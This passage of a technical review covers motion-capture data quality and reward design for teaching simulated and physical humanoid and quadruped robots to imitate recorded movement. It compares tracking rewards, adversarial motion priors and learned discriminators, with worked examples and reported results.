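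The team also tested which faults matter by removing the worst 10% of clips on one measure at a time. Performance improved by 2.6 points without the floating clips and by 1.0 without the clips with sliding feet. Removing clips with ground penetration made almost no difference, which fits SINK's good results. Removing clips that exceeded the robot's joint speed limits lowered performance by 2.8 points, probably because many of them contained fast, useful movements. The result for self-collision is unclear, since a table lists a drop of 3.0 but the text describes the effect as negligible.

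The cleanest recordings aren't always the most useful for training. The team ranked the clips by physical quality and trained a policy on each tenth. The policy trained on the cleanest tenth had a success rate of 94.6%, compared with 96.3% for the tenth between 60% and 70% of the way down the ranking and 92.2% for the worst tenth. The cleanest clips tend to show people standing still or moving cautiously.

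In SONIC, success rose as Luo and colleagues increased the training set from about 20,000 clips to 317,000, which seems to conflict with Guan and colleagues' result. But Luo and colleagues spread every subset evenly across types of movement and tested the policies partly on types missing from training, while Guan and colleagues' main test used 140 motions from AMASS, the collection they had trained on. An hour of well-chosen movement may cover everyday motion and still leave a robot unprepared for sword fighting or crawling.

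### What remains scarce

Even large collections consist mostly of everyday movement. HumanTracker has 89 hours of it, but only 11 hours of highly dynamic movement and 5 hours of kneeling, sitting, rolling and getting up. The best controller that Liu and colleagues tested completed 94% of the everyday clips and 33% of the ground clips, and two of the four controllers completed no ground clips. Low postures are hard for a robot regardless of its training data, so the shortage of data explains only part of this gap. Accidental falls are even harder to collect, because a performer who stages a fall knows it is coming.

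All the collections in the table record people. Animals are harder to record because they can't follow a shooting schedule or repeat a turn ten times on request. Escontrela and colleagues worked with only 4.5 seconds of recorded dog movement.

Recordings of people handling objects need to capture the object as well as the person's skeleton. If someone holds a box 40 centimetres wide and a program shrinks the movement by a third for a smaller robot, the hands end up 27 centimetres apart, inside the box. About 5% of SONIC's training clips involve props or handling objects, and HumanTracker has 48 hours of movements associated with objects or surroundings. But HumanTracker's released clips contain only the person's and robot's motion, not the object's.

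In *InterReal*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted their retargeting to keep the hands in contact with the object in two tasks, picking up a box and pushing one, and checked the result in a physics simulator. They then shifted the box to several nearby positions and recalculated the arm angles so that the hands still touched it in the same places. This produced many training examples from one recording, all of the same action with the same box.

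The recorded motion also lacks contact forces, because motion capture cameras, like ordinary ones, can't measure them. The retargeted motion can place the robot's palms on the sides of the box, but the policy has to learn during training how hard to squeeze.

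## Rewarding a robot for following a recorded motion

A retargeted recording gives a pose for every frame, but a robot learning by trial and error won't match any pose exactly. A tracking reward scores the differences frame by frame. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, how much each one counts, and how far the robot can stray before it gets no reward.

### The DeepMimic reward

Many current tracking rewards are variations on one written for animated characters. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, taught a simulated humanoid 24 skills, including walking, cartwheels and backflips, from recordings lasting between about half a second and five seconds. At each step the humanoid earned

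$$r^I = 0.65\,r^p + 0.1\,r^v + 0.15\,r^e + 0.1\,r^c$$

The pose term r^p compares the angles of the joints with those in the recording, and the velocity term r^v compares how fast the joints turn. The end-effector term r^e compares the positions of the hands and feet, and r^c compares the position of the centre of mass. With Δ for the difference between the humanoid and the recording, the terms are

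$$r^p = e^{-2\sum_j \Delta\theta_j^2} \qquad r^v = e^{-0.1\sum_j \Delta\omega_j^2} \qquad r^e = e^{-40\sum_k \Delta p_k^2} \qquad r^c = e^{-10\,\Delta c^2}$$

Angles are in radians, joint speeds in radians per second and distances in metres. Every term is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the errors grow. The table uses invented errors to show the calculation for one frame in which the 12-joint humanoid follows the recorded motion fairly well.

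| Term | Error in this frame | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.1 radians at every joint | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Velocity | 0.5 radians per second at every joint | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Hands and feet | 5 cm each | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Centre of mass | 5 cm | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.78** |

Tripling the joint errors to 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, would cut the pose score from 0.79 to 0.12. Because the formula adds up the errors, the same error at each joint lowers the score more for bodies with more joints. A dragon in the same study has 31 joints and would score 0.54 with an error of 0.1 radians at each.

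If the character also has a task to perform, it earns a separate task reward, r^G:

$$r = 0.7\,r^I + 0.3\,r^G$$

The task reward r^G for walking in a chosen direction is exp(−2.5 max(0, v* − v)²), where v* is the desired speed in metres per second and v is the character's speed in that direction. The character loses reward for moving slower than v* but not for moving faster. Peng and colleagues used the same weights, 0.7 and 0.3, for every task.

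### Where episodes start and end

This reward alone was not enough to teach acrobatics. A humanoid that jumps but can't yet land a backflip earns less than one that never jumps, so training discourages jumping. Peng and colleagues therefore started each episode at a random point in the recording. Some attempts began partway through the flip, so the humanoid could learn to land before it learned to take off.

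They also ended an episode as soon as a part such as the torso or head touched the ground, so the character earned no reward for the rest of the attempt. They measured the effect of each choice by training policies without it. The table gives the final policy's return as a share of the maximum, in tests that always started from the same state and continued after a fall.

| Skill | Random starts and early ending | Early ending only | Random starts only |
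|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Spinning kick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When episodes did not end early, some characters fell over and mimed the movement while lying on the floor. As printed, the reward's pose and velocity terms compare only the joints, so a character on its back could still receive up to 0.75 per step from them.

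The backflip result shows that a policy can score almost as well without learning the recorded motion. Trained without random starts, the humanoid learned a small backwards hop instead of a flip, yet it scored 0.73, compared with 0.79 for a policy that did flip. The hop probably matched the recording closely before take-off and after landing. Most of these figures come from a single training run, though Peng and colleagues report consistent behaviour across runs.

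A physical robot can't easily start an attempt in mid-air, so random starts are mainly useful in simulation. Longer recordings need a better way to choose starting points. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1 on recordings of about three minutes each that mix easy and hard movements. They divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more episodes in the pieces that led to failures. With uniform starts, policies for three long recordings still failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance after 30,000 rounds of training. With the new starting points, all three completed their recordings within 10,000 rounds.

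### Choosing how much error to tolerate

Liao and colleagues write each of their tracking terms as

$$r = e^{-\bar{e}/\sigma^2}$$

where ē is the squared error averaged over selected parts of the body and σ is the scale, which sets how quickly the score falls. They chose their scales by experiment and don't print the values. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MimicAll*, a study of tracking on many humanoids, list a scale of 0.3 for position errors. If every body part is off by the same distance, Liao and colleagues' formula gives these scores for that scale, in metres, and for a narrower and a wider one:

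| Position error | σ = 0.1 m | σ = 0.3 m | σ = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 m | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 m | practically 0 | 0.0001 | 0.44 |

At a scale of 0.3 metres, a robot that reduces its error from 0.9 to 0.8 metres gains only 0.0007 in reward. The same improvement from 0.3 to 0.2 metres gains 0.27, about 400 times as much. A robot that starts far from the recording therefore gets almost no guidance, much as it would with a sparse reward. At a scale of 0.1 metres, the reward is already nearly flat at an error of 0.3 metres.

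A scale of 1 metre guides the robot from much farther away, but it barely rewards accuracy. Correcting the last 10 centimetres of error adds only 0.01 to the score, even though a foot 10 centimetres too high doesn't touch the floor. The score changes fastest at an error of σ/√2, or about 21 centimetres for a scale of 0.3 metres, so the scale determines which errors the robot gains most by correcting.

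Starting episodes from poses in the recording makes a narrow scale easier to use, because the error begins near zero. Ending episodes early limits the time the robot spends where the score is flat. A scale that works with these two techniques might give no guidance to a robot that always starts from a standing pose, so copying the scale without the training set-up is risky.

Averaging can hide a large error in one body part. Suppose the score averages over ten body parts, and one hand is 30 centimetres out of place while the rest are perfect. With a scale of 0.3 metres, the position score is still 0.90, even though the hand might have missed a door handle completely. The DeepMimic formula has a separate term that adds up the errors of the hands and feet, and the same mistake would cut that term to 0.03.

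The designer must also choose where to measure position from. In Li and colleagues' tests on familiar kinds of robot, the policies strayed from the recorded path by an average of about 0.6 to 1.1 metres, but relative to the hips, their body parts were only 5 to 7 centimetres out of place. If the reward compared absolute locations, a robot that danced perfectly 0.9 metres from its mark would earn almost nothing for position. Liao and colleagues avoid this by shifting the target horizontally to the robot's location and turning it to face the same way. They keep the target's height unchanged, so the robot can drift sideways without losing reward but loses reward if it sinks into a crouch. This suits a dance, but a robot that has to reach a particular chair needs an extra reward for its location.

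### Whether each motion needs its own weights

In *AMOR*, a Disney Research project, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) describe choosing the weights of a tracking reward as tedious and slow. The reward's terms conflict, and the right compromise depends on the motion and the robot. For example, they found that following a fast dance closely made the legs jitter, while smoother movement followed the dance less accurately. Retargeting errors make some of these conflicts worse. They also write that physical robots typically need much heavier smoothness terms than simulated ones.

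*Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) trains a simulated body driven by muscles. It similarly calls the tuning "laborious, task-specific" and replaces the weighted sum with a network that learns to score the errors.

Liao and colleagues, by contrast, trained policies for 25 recordings from LaFAN1 with the same settings. Their reward has four equally weighted tracking terms, for the position, orientation, speed and rate of turn of the body parts. Three penalties discourage the robot from exceeding its joint limits, changing its commands abruptly and hitting itself. Every policy completed its recording in a second simulator, and a physical G1 then performed selected parts of the recordings, including two cartwheels in a row, sprints and a jump with a full turn.

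The G1 also held two difficult one-legged balances from an earlier system, HuB, whose developers had tuned parameters for each motion. This is direct evidence that those motions don't need individual tuning, although the robot sometimes had to recover its balance. The paper lists the parts the physical robot completed but gives no failure rate for them.

Li and colleagues used one set of reward weights and scales to train a single policy on 4,096 simulated bodies, made by varying the proportions, masses and motors of 16 kinds of humanoid. The weight was 1 for the positions and orientations of body parts, and 0.5 for their speeds, the joints and each term describing the body's root. When tested on bodies from training but with new walking and running styles, most versions of the policy completed over 90% of the 30-second tests.

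Their definition of success is loose, however, because a policy failed only if some body part was at least 0.8 metres or 1.6 radians (92 degrees) from its target, relative to the robot, for a tenth of a second. On eleven LaFAN1 recordings kept out of training, which include getting up from the floor, the success rate was 61% to 68% on the same bodies and never exceeded 8.2% on new kinds of humanoid. The low rate on new humanoids isn't evidence against the shared reward, because a policy can fail on an unfamiliar body whatever reward it trained on.

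The DeepMimic paper lists only one set of reward weights and scales for all its characters. The walk scored 0.99 on both the humanoid and a model of the Atlas robot, which is almost four times as heavy, but the spinning kick fell from 0.75 on the humanoid to 0.48 on Atlas. The kick might simply be harder with a heavier body, so the drop doesn't show that different reward weights would have helped.

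These findings are more compatible than they seem. Liao and colleagues show that one reward can be good enough for many motions on one robot, and Li and colleagues show that one reward can work on many robots in simulation. Neither team compared its shared weights with weights tuned for each case, so neither shows how much tuning would improve quality. Shared settings are a reasonable start for an engineer who needs a humanoid to perform many ordinary motions, but an animator who wants one pirouette to look right on one machine may still have to tune the weights.

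Shared settings also leave some choices to the designer. Liao and colleagues had to find four scales, three penalty weights and several thresholds for ending an episode. They set the stiffness of each joint with a formula based on its motor, and kept the values low so that the robot would absorb impacts. Li and colleagues used separate motor settings for each robot. Some of the tuning that designers no longer did in the reward had to be done in these motor settings.

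### A policy that takes the weights as an input

Alegre and colleagues tried to make tuning less laborious by doing it after training. Their policy receives seven weights along with its usual inputs. The weights cover the upper body, the lower body, the feet, the hands and feet as rigid parts, the body's orientation, its speeds, and smoothness. They are never negative and always add up to 1.

Each training episode uses a different random set of weights. The program records the seven rewards separately, and the training algorithm learns to predict the future total of each one. It then combines the seven predictions using that episode's weights to judge whether an action was good. Two simplified movements show why the weights have to be an input:

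| Movement | Tracking | Smoothness | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Soft | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The sharp movement is better with the first pair of weights and the soft one with the second. Because the policy takes the weights as input, it can learn both movements and produce the one better suited to the current weights. After training, a person can change the weights and immediately see the robot move differently.

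Training took about five days on one graphics card for each character. The team then adjusted the weights for a physical two-legged robot with 20 joints. Putting more weight on smoothness reduced its jitter in a dance. For a double pirouette, the robot needed a high weight on speed at the start, to build up its spin, and more weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these settings took about a day. If each adjustment had required five days of retraining, ten adjustments would have taken 50 days.

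Alegre and colleagues also trained a second network to choose the weights during the movement. The average joint error of a simulated humanoid fell from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55 degrees, an improvement of less than 5%. They didn't compare the network with hand-tuned weights, and equal weights are a fairly weak baseline.

The flexible policy learned more slowly than a policy with fixed weights and had not caught up by the end of the comparison. The designer also has to scale the seven rewards to similar sizes for each body before training. For the reward on changes between successive commands, the team used a multiplier of 0.00001 on the humanoid and 1.5 on the physical robot, which is 150,000 times larger. Adjusting the weights also can't make up for a missing term, so a designer who forgets to discourage self-collision would still have to retrain.

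### Training a tracker in minutes

Tuning also takes less time when retraining is fast. *Trust What Repeats* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2026) reports that trackers such as SONIC, built for libraries of 100 hours or more, have taken days to train on many graphics cards.

*SuperMimic* (2026) reduced this by training a network, called a world model, to predict what the simulator will do next. Because a world model is a neural network, the computer can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the reward over the following steps, and use that calculation to adjust the policy instead of relying on trial and error.

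This method works well with tracking rewards because an exponential score changes smoothly as the robot moves. A sparse reward would give the method no slope to follow. Falling is also a yes-or-no event, so for these calculations Dang and Edelkamp's program replaces it with a probability of survival that changes gradually.

Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, built on this method and trained one policy for all 40 LaFAN1 clips in an average of 3.4 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. Training stopped once three successive saved policies had earned at least 82% of the highest possible return without failing any clip. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) reports reaching the same target in 0.86 minutes on four cards, using slightly more total computing. Dang and Edelkamp also cite InstantMimic, which keeps ordinary trial-and-error training but is designed to run on graphics cards.

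Trying 40 versions of a reward at 3.4 minutes each would take about two and a quarter hours on one card. The automated search for humanoid rewards described earlier took 240 to 360 hours to train 40 policies, though for different tasks. An engineer could test several scales for the position term in a morning and choose one from the results instead of copying a value from another paper.

The real waiting time is a little longer than the time reported in *XMimic and XSoma*, which excludes testing saved policies. Its programs also need 20 to 40 seconds to start, or up to about three minutes if the computer has to compile them first. Changing the reward's code might require recompiling, which would bring the wait closer to four minutes than one.

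The 82% target is also well below the best tracking results. Dang and Edelkamp reached 93.5% on LaFAN1 with longer training, compared with 90.6% for SuperMimic. On a training library of 223 hours, their method matched SuperMimic's final score in 1.2 hours, while SuperMimic took about 2.5 hours to reach it. Weights that look good after three minutes could turn out badly after hours of training, as Pan and colleagues found with faulty rewards in other tasks.

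A fast method can also mislead an engineer about the cause of a failure. Dang and Edelkamp changed a policy's actions in the direction indicated by a signal from the world model, then checked the result in the simulator. The simulator produced 94% of the predicted gain when the signal was weaker than usual, but only 1% when it was more than 30 times as strong as usual. They therefore limited the influence of the strongest signals. Without that limit, an engineer could easily mistake an error in the world model for a fault in the reward.

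Returns from different rewards can't be compared directly. Widening the scale from 0.3 to 1 metre raises the score for a 30-centimetre error from 0.37 to 0.91, even if the robot moves the same way. To choose between the two scales, the engineer has to watch the robot or use a measure that doesn't depend on the scale, such as the average joint error. Watching the robot could take longer than training it if there are 40 policies to compare.

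These results, with training times of minutes, come from simulation. If training takes minutes instead of days, a policy with adjustable weights saves less time. It still lets an engineer change the weights while the physical robot is running, and mistakes such as the jitter in the Disney robot's dance may appear only on the physical robot.

### What a tracking reward leaves out

Following a recording exactly often fails to accomplish what the movement was for. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to kick a randomly placed target and another to throw a ball at one. Their rewards for these tasks gave 1 point per step after a hit and exp(−4d²) before it, where d is the distance to the target in metres. They trained policies with both kinds of reward and with each one alone, then tested each policy 100 times:

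| Reward | Kicks that hit the target | Throws that hit the target |
|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 19% | 5% |
| Task only | 55% | 93% |
| Both | 99% | 75% |

The recording helped the humanoid succeed at the kick. In the throwing task, the humanoid hit the target more often without the recording, but it did so by running towards the target with the ball. The task reward is the same whether the humanoid throws the ball or carries it to the target. When the imitation and task rewards are combined, copying the pitch perfectly earns 0.7 points per step even if the ball misses, while hitting the target adds only 0.3. These weights therefore favour a proper throw, though the humanoid hits the target somewhat less often.

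A tracking reward can favour failing the task. Suppose a recorded jump covers 1.1 metres and the robot has to clear a gap of 1.5 metres. If the reward measures absolute position, landing safely puts the robot 0.4 metres from its target and scores 0.17 with an error scale of 0.3 metres, while copying the recorded jump and falling into the gap scores 1. Shifting the target to the robot's position, as Liao and colleagues do, removes this penalty but gives the robot no reason to jump farther.

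Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking*, only partly relaxed the tracking. They picked a few important moments in a recorded jump, such as take-off and landing, and shifted the landing forwards or backwards to make jumps of different lengths. The robot earned rewards for its location only at those moments, but for its posture at every step. Two other networks adjusted the movement's speed and corrected the actions to match.

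From one recording of a 1.1-metre jump, Huang and colleagues trained for jumps of 0.2 metres or more and tested a physical G1 at four distances between 0.4 and 1.2 metres. However, someone has to choose the moments and write the editing rule for each task, and they only chose tasks where this is fairly straightforward. Their reward also has 16 weighted terms, compared with seven in *BeyondMimic*.

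Timing causes a similar problem. The DeepMimic policies follow a clock that advances at a constant rate, so a character delayed by a push has to catch up with the recording to earn its full reward. A person would probably recover first and then continue the motion. Peng and colleagues suggest that removing the fixed clock could produce more natural recoveries.

In another experiment, the researchers let the humanoid follow more than one recording. They scored it against five clips of walking and turning and used the highest score as the reward. It learned to switch between clips as it changed direction. The method works best when the movements are similar. When the researchers combined very different ones, such as a front flip and a side flip, the policy could learn to imitate only some of them.

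Liao and colleagues left the tracking reward unchanged and added flexibility afterwards. They used tracking policies to generate examples of walking, then trained a model to predict the robot's next movements and actions. While the robot runs, a hand-written objective steers these predictions, for example by penalising the squared difference between the predicted speed and the speed set by a joystick. In 80% of 50 tests, the robot followed a series of joystick commands without falling. The designer can change the objective without retraining the model, but has to write one for each task. The model also has trouble switching between very different skills.

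Motions that involve objects are harder to follow because the target motion usually describes only the body. In *MimicAll*, 15 of the 64 training recordings involve obstacles, and Li and colleagues leave simulating the obstacles to future work. If the performer steps onto a box 30 centimetres high and the robot has only a flat floor, it can't hold the recorded pose, however good its policy. They later continued training without those 15 recordings and success improved, though the extra training alone might explain this.

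If a recording shows someone carrying a box and the reward compares only body movements, the robot earns the same score whether the box is in its hands or on the floor. The designer can add a reward for the box's position, but then someone has to record the box's path or decide where it should go, and choose another weight and scale.

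## Learning the movement reward from recordings

A tracking reward requires a target pose for every moment, which a recorded dance provides. But if someone steers a robot with a joystick, no recording contains that exact series of speeds and turns, so the designer has to write another program that picks a clip to follow at each moment. A style reward makes that program unnecessary because it scores short pieces of movement by how much they resemble the recordings as a whole.

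*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adversarial Motion Priors, a way to learn a movement reward for animated characters from recordings. Robotics researchers have since adopted the method widely to avoid writing reward terms for movement style by hand.

### How Adversarial Motion Priors works

The method compares transitions, which are pairs of successive moments in a movement. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the two moments are a thirtieth of a second apart. A neural network called the discriminator learns to distinguish recorded transitions from the policy's own. Training repeats this cycle:

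1. The policy moves the simulated character, and the discriminator gives each transition a score, D.
2. The program converts each score into a style reward and adds a reward for the task.
3. The program draws random transitions from the recordings and from the policy's attempts, and trains the discriminator to output 1 for the recordings and −1 for the policy.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the combined reward.

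The style reward is

$$r^S = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right]$$

A transition with a score of 1, which the discriminator classifies as coming from a recording, gets a reward of 1 − 0.25 × 0², or 1. A score of 0 is inconclusive and gives a reward of 1 − 0.25 × 1², or 0.75. A score of −1 gives a reward of 1 − 0.25 × 2², or 0.

With equal numbers of transitions from each source, an ideal discriminator would output

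$$D = \frac{g - b}{g + b}$$

where g is how common a transition is in the recordings and b is how common it is in the policy's attempts. If the policy makes a movement three times as often as the recordings do, D is −0.5 and the reward is 0.44. If it makes the movement a third as often, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.94. The reward therefore falls for movements that the policy overuses, much as retraining a success classifier removes the reward for a misleading image. A policy that imitated the recordings perfectly would earn 0.75 at every step, not 1.

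The combined reward is

$$r = w^G r^G + w^S r^S$$

where r^G is the task reward. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for every task.

In one task, a humanoid had to reach a target and hit it. Some of the recordings showed walking and others showed punching, but none showed both. The humanoid learned to walk to the target and then punch it, although nobody had programmed the switch. A steering task used 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, just over seven minutes in total. The humanoid walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5.

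This flexibility makes exact imitation harder. Peng and colleagues trained policies on single clips with the style reward and compared them with policies trained on DeepMimic's tracking reward. They first aligned the timing of each movement with the recording, since their policies aren't synchronized with it. Tracking was still more accurate on 18 of the 20 clips. For a walk, the average joint position error was 1.8 centimetres with tracking and 3.0 with the style reward, and either might be accurate enough for a game character. For a backflip, the errors were 7.6 and 15.0 centimetres.

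### Three rewards for one quadruped

Escontrela and colleagues tested whether a learned style reward could replace hand-written terms. They trained the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, to follow commanded speeds and turning rates, using three rewards. The first rewarded only the task. The second was the reward described earlier, with 13 hand-written style terms. The third combined a task reward with a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. This recording contains about 135 transitions at the policy's 30 steps per second.

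The recordings came from another team, so the experiment doesn't show what it costs to record a dog. Escontrela and colleagues retargeted the recordings to the A1 robot, then trained a policy for 16 hours on one graphics card. They simulated 5,280 robots at once, which produced about 4.2 years of experience.

To compare efficiency, they used the cost of transport:

$$\text{COT} = \frac{P}{W v}$$

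P is the mechanical power that the motors put into the joints, W is the robot's weight in newtons and v is its speed. A cost of 1 means that travelling a metre takes as much energy as lifting the robot a metre. The results, all from simulation, were:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual speed, no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Actual speed, hand-written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
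| Actual speed, learned style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport, no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, learned style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

(The paper's text gives 1.65 as the highest cost with hand-written terms, but its table never exceeds 1.54.)

Without a style reward, the robot followed the command most closely at three of the four speeds, but it did so by vibrating its legs against the ground, which worked only because the simulator models contact imperfectly. For a robot of about 12 kilograms, the energy use at the slowest speed corresponds to roughly 710 watts without a style reward, 76 with the hand-written terms and 46 with the learned style. The team judged the vibrating policy too violent to run on the physical robot, although an engineer who looked only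 at speed errors would have chosen it.

The robot used 21% to 32% less energy per metre with the learned style than with the hand-written terms, but it was no better at the task. It moved 4% to 10% too slowly with the learned style and 2.5% to 10% too fast with the hand-written terms.

Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy picked up efficient habits that dogs acquired through evolution. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, the robot changed from a pace to a canter, much as animals change gait to save energy. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the team didn't try recordings of an inefficient animal. They also don't report raising the torque penalties in the hand-written reward, which might have narrowed the gap. The comparison is still strong evidence that a few seconds of suitable recorded movement can replace 13 hand-written reward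 terms on one robot. The physical A1 also followed changing speeds and a route with sharp turns, although the recorded dog had not moved at those exact speeds.

### Learning how much each tracking error counts

A style reward can't replace a tracking reward when an animator wants an exact copy of a movement. In *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) kept the frame-by-frame comparison but replaced the weighted sum with a discriminator.

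At each step, their program subtracts the character's state from the target state. The result is a list of errors, Δ, in the positions, rotations and speeds of the body and joints. The discriminator learns to output 1 for a list of zeros and 0 for the errors that the policy actually makes. The list of zeros is its only positive example, since perfect tracking looks the same for every movement. The policy earns

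$$r = -\log\left(1 - D(\Delta)\right)$$

which is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9.

If the character already matches the recorded joint angles but its feet are 10 centimetres out of place, the joint errors no longer help the discriminator recognise the policy. The discriminator's output comes to depend mainly on the feet, so correcting them earns more reward than before. As the feet improve, the discriminator gives more weight to the remaining errors. Zhang and colleagues saw this shift in a simple test in which a network had to fit a curve through 512 points. The discriminator gave increasing weight to the points that the curve still missed.

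A discriminator could also succeed by giving 1 to perfect tracking and 0 to any error, however small. As with a sparse reward, the policy would then get no credit for reducing its error unless it tracked perfectly. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a gradient penalty, which raises the discriminator's loss if its output changes steeply near the policy's errors. Without the penalty, policies often failed to learn.

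They compared the learned reward with a five-term version of DeepMimic's reward on 13 single clips and two larger collections. The learned reward had the smaller average position error on nine of these 15 datasets and DeepMimic's on five, with one tie. Some of the differences were only a millimetre. The table shows the closest results, the largest gaps, and two movements that the learned reward failed to teach.

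| Movement | Error with DeepMimic's reward | Error with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.9 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Part of LaFAN1 (91 minutes) | 2.9 cm | 2.8 cm |
| Cartwheel | 14.4 cm | 1.7 cm |
| Vault over obstacles | 22.3 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Run | 1.3 cm | 16.5 cm |
| Sideflip | 13.8 cm | 14.5 cm |
| Roll | 11.5 cm | 15.2 cm |

With the learned reward, the humanoid stood on the ground instead of doing the sideflip, and lay down and got up again instead of rolling. In the run, it fell behind the recorded position. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because position accounts for only three numbers in a long list of errors, and the gradient penalty stops the discriminator from giving them enough weight.

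DeepMimic's reward gave less consistent results on some acrobatics. In about half of the training runs for the cartwheel and backflip, the policy settled on a poor imitation. But these runs didn't end an episode when the character strayed too far from the recording. Peng (2025), in *MimicKit*, a software package that includes both methods, reports that tracking is generally much more accurate and consistent with this rule. Zhang and colleagues disabled it because their comparison included Adversarial Motion Priors, which has no target pose to stray from. In ordinary use, DeepMimic's reward probably gives more consistent results than the table suggests.

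### How sensitive the hand-written reward was

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on the LaFAN1 recordings with six settings of DeepMimic's weights and scales. Three settings worked well. Of the other three, one gave accurate positions but visible jitter, one made learning slow, and one made learning slow and tracking poor.

The scales seem to have mattered more than the weights. The slow and bad settings used the default weights but different scales. Another setting kept the default scales and tripled the weight on the centre of mass, and it worked well. In the bad setting, the multiplier on squared joint-speed errors was 1,000 times the default. With that multiplier, an error of 1 radian per second at a single fully weighted joint would cut the joint-speed score to 0.00005, compared with 0.99 at the default, so this term would give the policy almost no guidance.

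DeepMimic's version of the reward had five weights, five scales and 14 joint weights, and Zhang and colleagues had to retune them for a second body, Sony's EVAL robot. The learned reward replaced these 24 numbers with one, the strength of the gradient penalty, which also needed some tuning. It was 1 for most of the humanoid's movements but 0.1 for a climb.

Training on a single clip with the learned reward took about 9 hours on an A100 graphics card, compared with 6.5 hours for DeepMimic's reward. Retraining even once to correct the weights in DeepMimic's reward would take longer than the roughly 2.5 hours it saves.

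The method can also combine errors that don't involve recordings. For a simulated Go1 quadruped, Zhang and colleagues gave the discriminator 12 errors, including the differences between the actual and commanded speeds. The robot followed commanded speeds slightly less well than with a carefully tuned hand-written reward, but its body was steadier and it took longer strides. The discriminator sets how much each error counts, but the designer still has to define the errors. Zhang and colleagues had to choose target values for the body's height and the time its feet spend in the air, and set four thresholds, such as the torque below which the error counts as zero.

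### What the designer still chooses

The learned rewards replace many weights, but designers still make at least four kinds of choices:

| Choice | Adversarial Motion Priors | Quadruped with dog recordings | Tracking with a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the discriminator receives | Speeds, joint rotations, hand and foot positions | Speeds, joint angles, foot positions | Errors in speeds, rotations and positions |
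| Weight of the gradient penalty | 10 | 10 | 0.1 or 1 |
| Balance of task and movement | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.65 | Steering errors multiplied by 50 |
| Recordings | 1 to 56 clips | 4.5 seconds | One clip or a collection |

The choice of inputs to the discriminator can determine whether a policy learns a movement at all. When Peng and colleagues removed joint and body speeds from those inputs, a humanoid that was supposed to roll learned to hold one pose on the ground, even though the discriminator could still have inferred the speeds from two successive poses.

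The gradient penalty in Adversarial Motion Priors flattens the discriminator's output around the recorded transitions. Without it, the policy can overshoot the recorded movement and swing back. Peng and colleagues found that without the penalty, performance fluctuated widely and the final movements had visible faults. They set the penalty's weight to 10. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same method for comparison, they used a weight of 5 for their humanoid and 0.1 for the EVAL robot.

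The third choice matters when the task calls for a movement that the recordings lack. Suppose a recorded walk scores 0.7 for style and 0.3 for speed, and an unrecorded run scores 0.1 for style and 0.9 for speed. With equal weights, each earns 0.5. With the quadruped's weights, the walk earns 0.56 and the run 0.38, so the policy would keep walking however fast it was told to go. *DAMP* (2026), a method for walking humanoids, changes the balance during training, so the designer chooses a rule for changing it rather than a fixed number.

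Zhang and colleagues' factor of 50 has the same effect as a weight. In a test that combined imitating a recorded walk with steering, their policy did both better than one trained on DeepMimic's reward, with a speed error of 0.27 metres per second compared with 0.41. But the DeepMimic reward weighted imitation and steering equally, so some of the advantage might come from the factor of 50 rather than the discriminator.

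The choice of recordings limits what the policy can do. With all 56 clips, Peng and colleagues' humanoid earned 90% of the highest possible steering reward. It earned 46% with only the walking clips, because it never ran, and 63% with only the running clips, because it couldn't go slowly. The walking clips lasted nearly four minutes, so the lack of running probably lowered the reward more than the smaller amount of data did.

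### Unstable training and ignored recordings

The discriminator keeps changing while the policy learns, so the same movement can receive a reward of 0.9 early in training and 0.5 later. A falling style reward may mean that the policy has got worse or that the discriminator has improved. Engineers can therefore learn little about progress from plotting the return, which is a simple check when the reward is fixed. They need a separate measure, such as the joint error that Peng and colleagues calculated after aligning the movement's timing with the recording.

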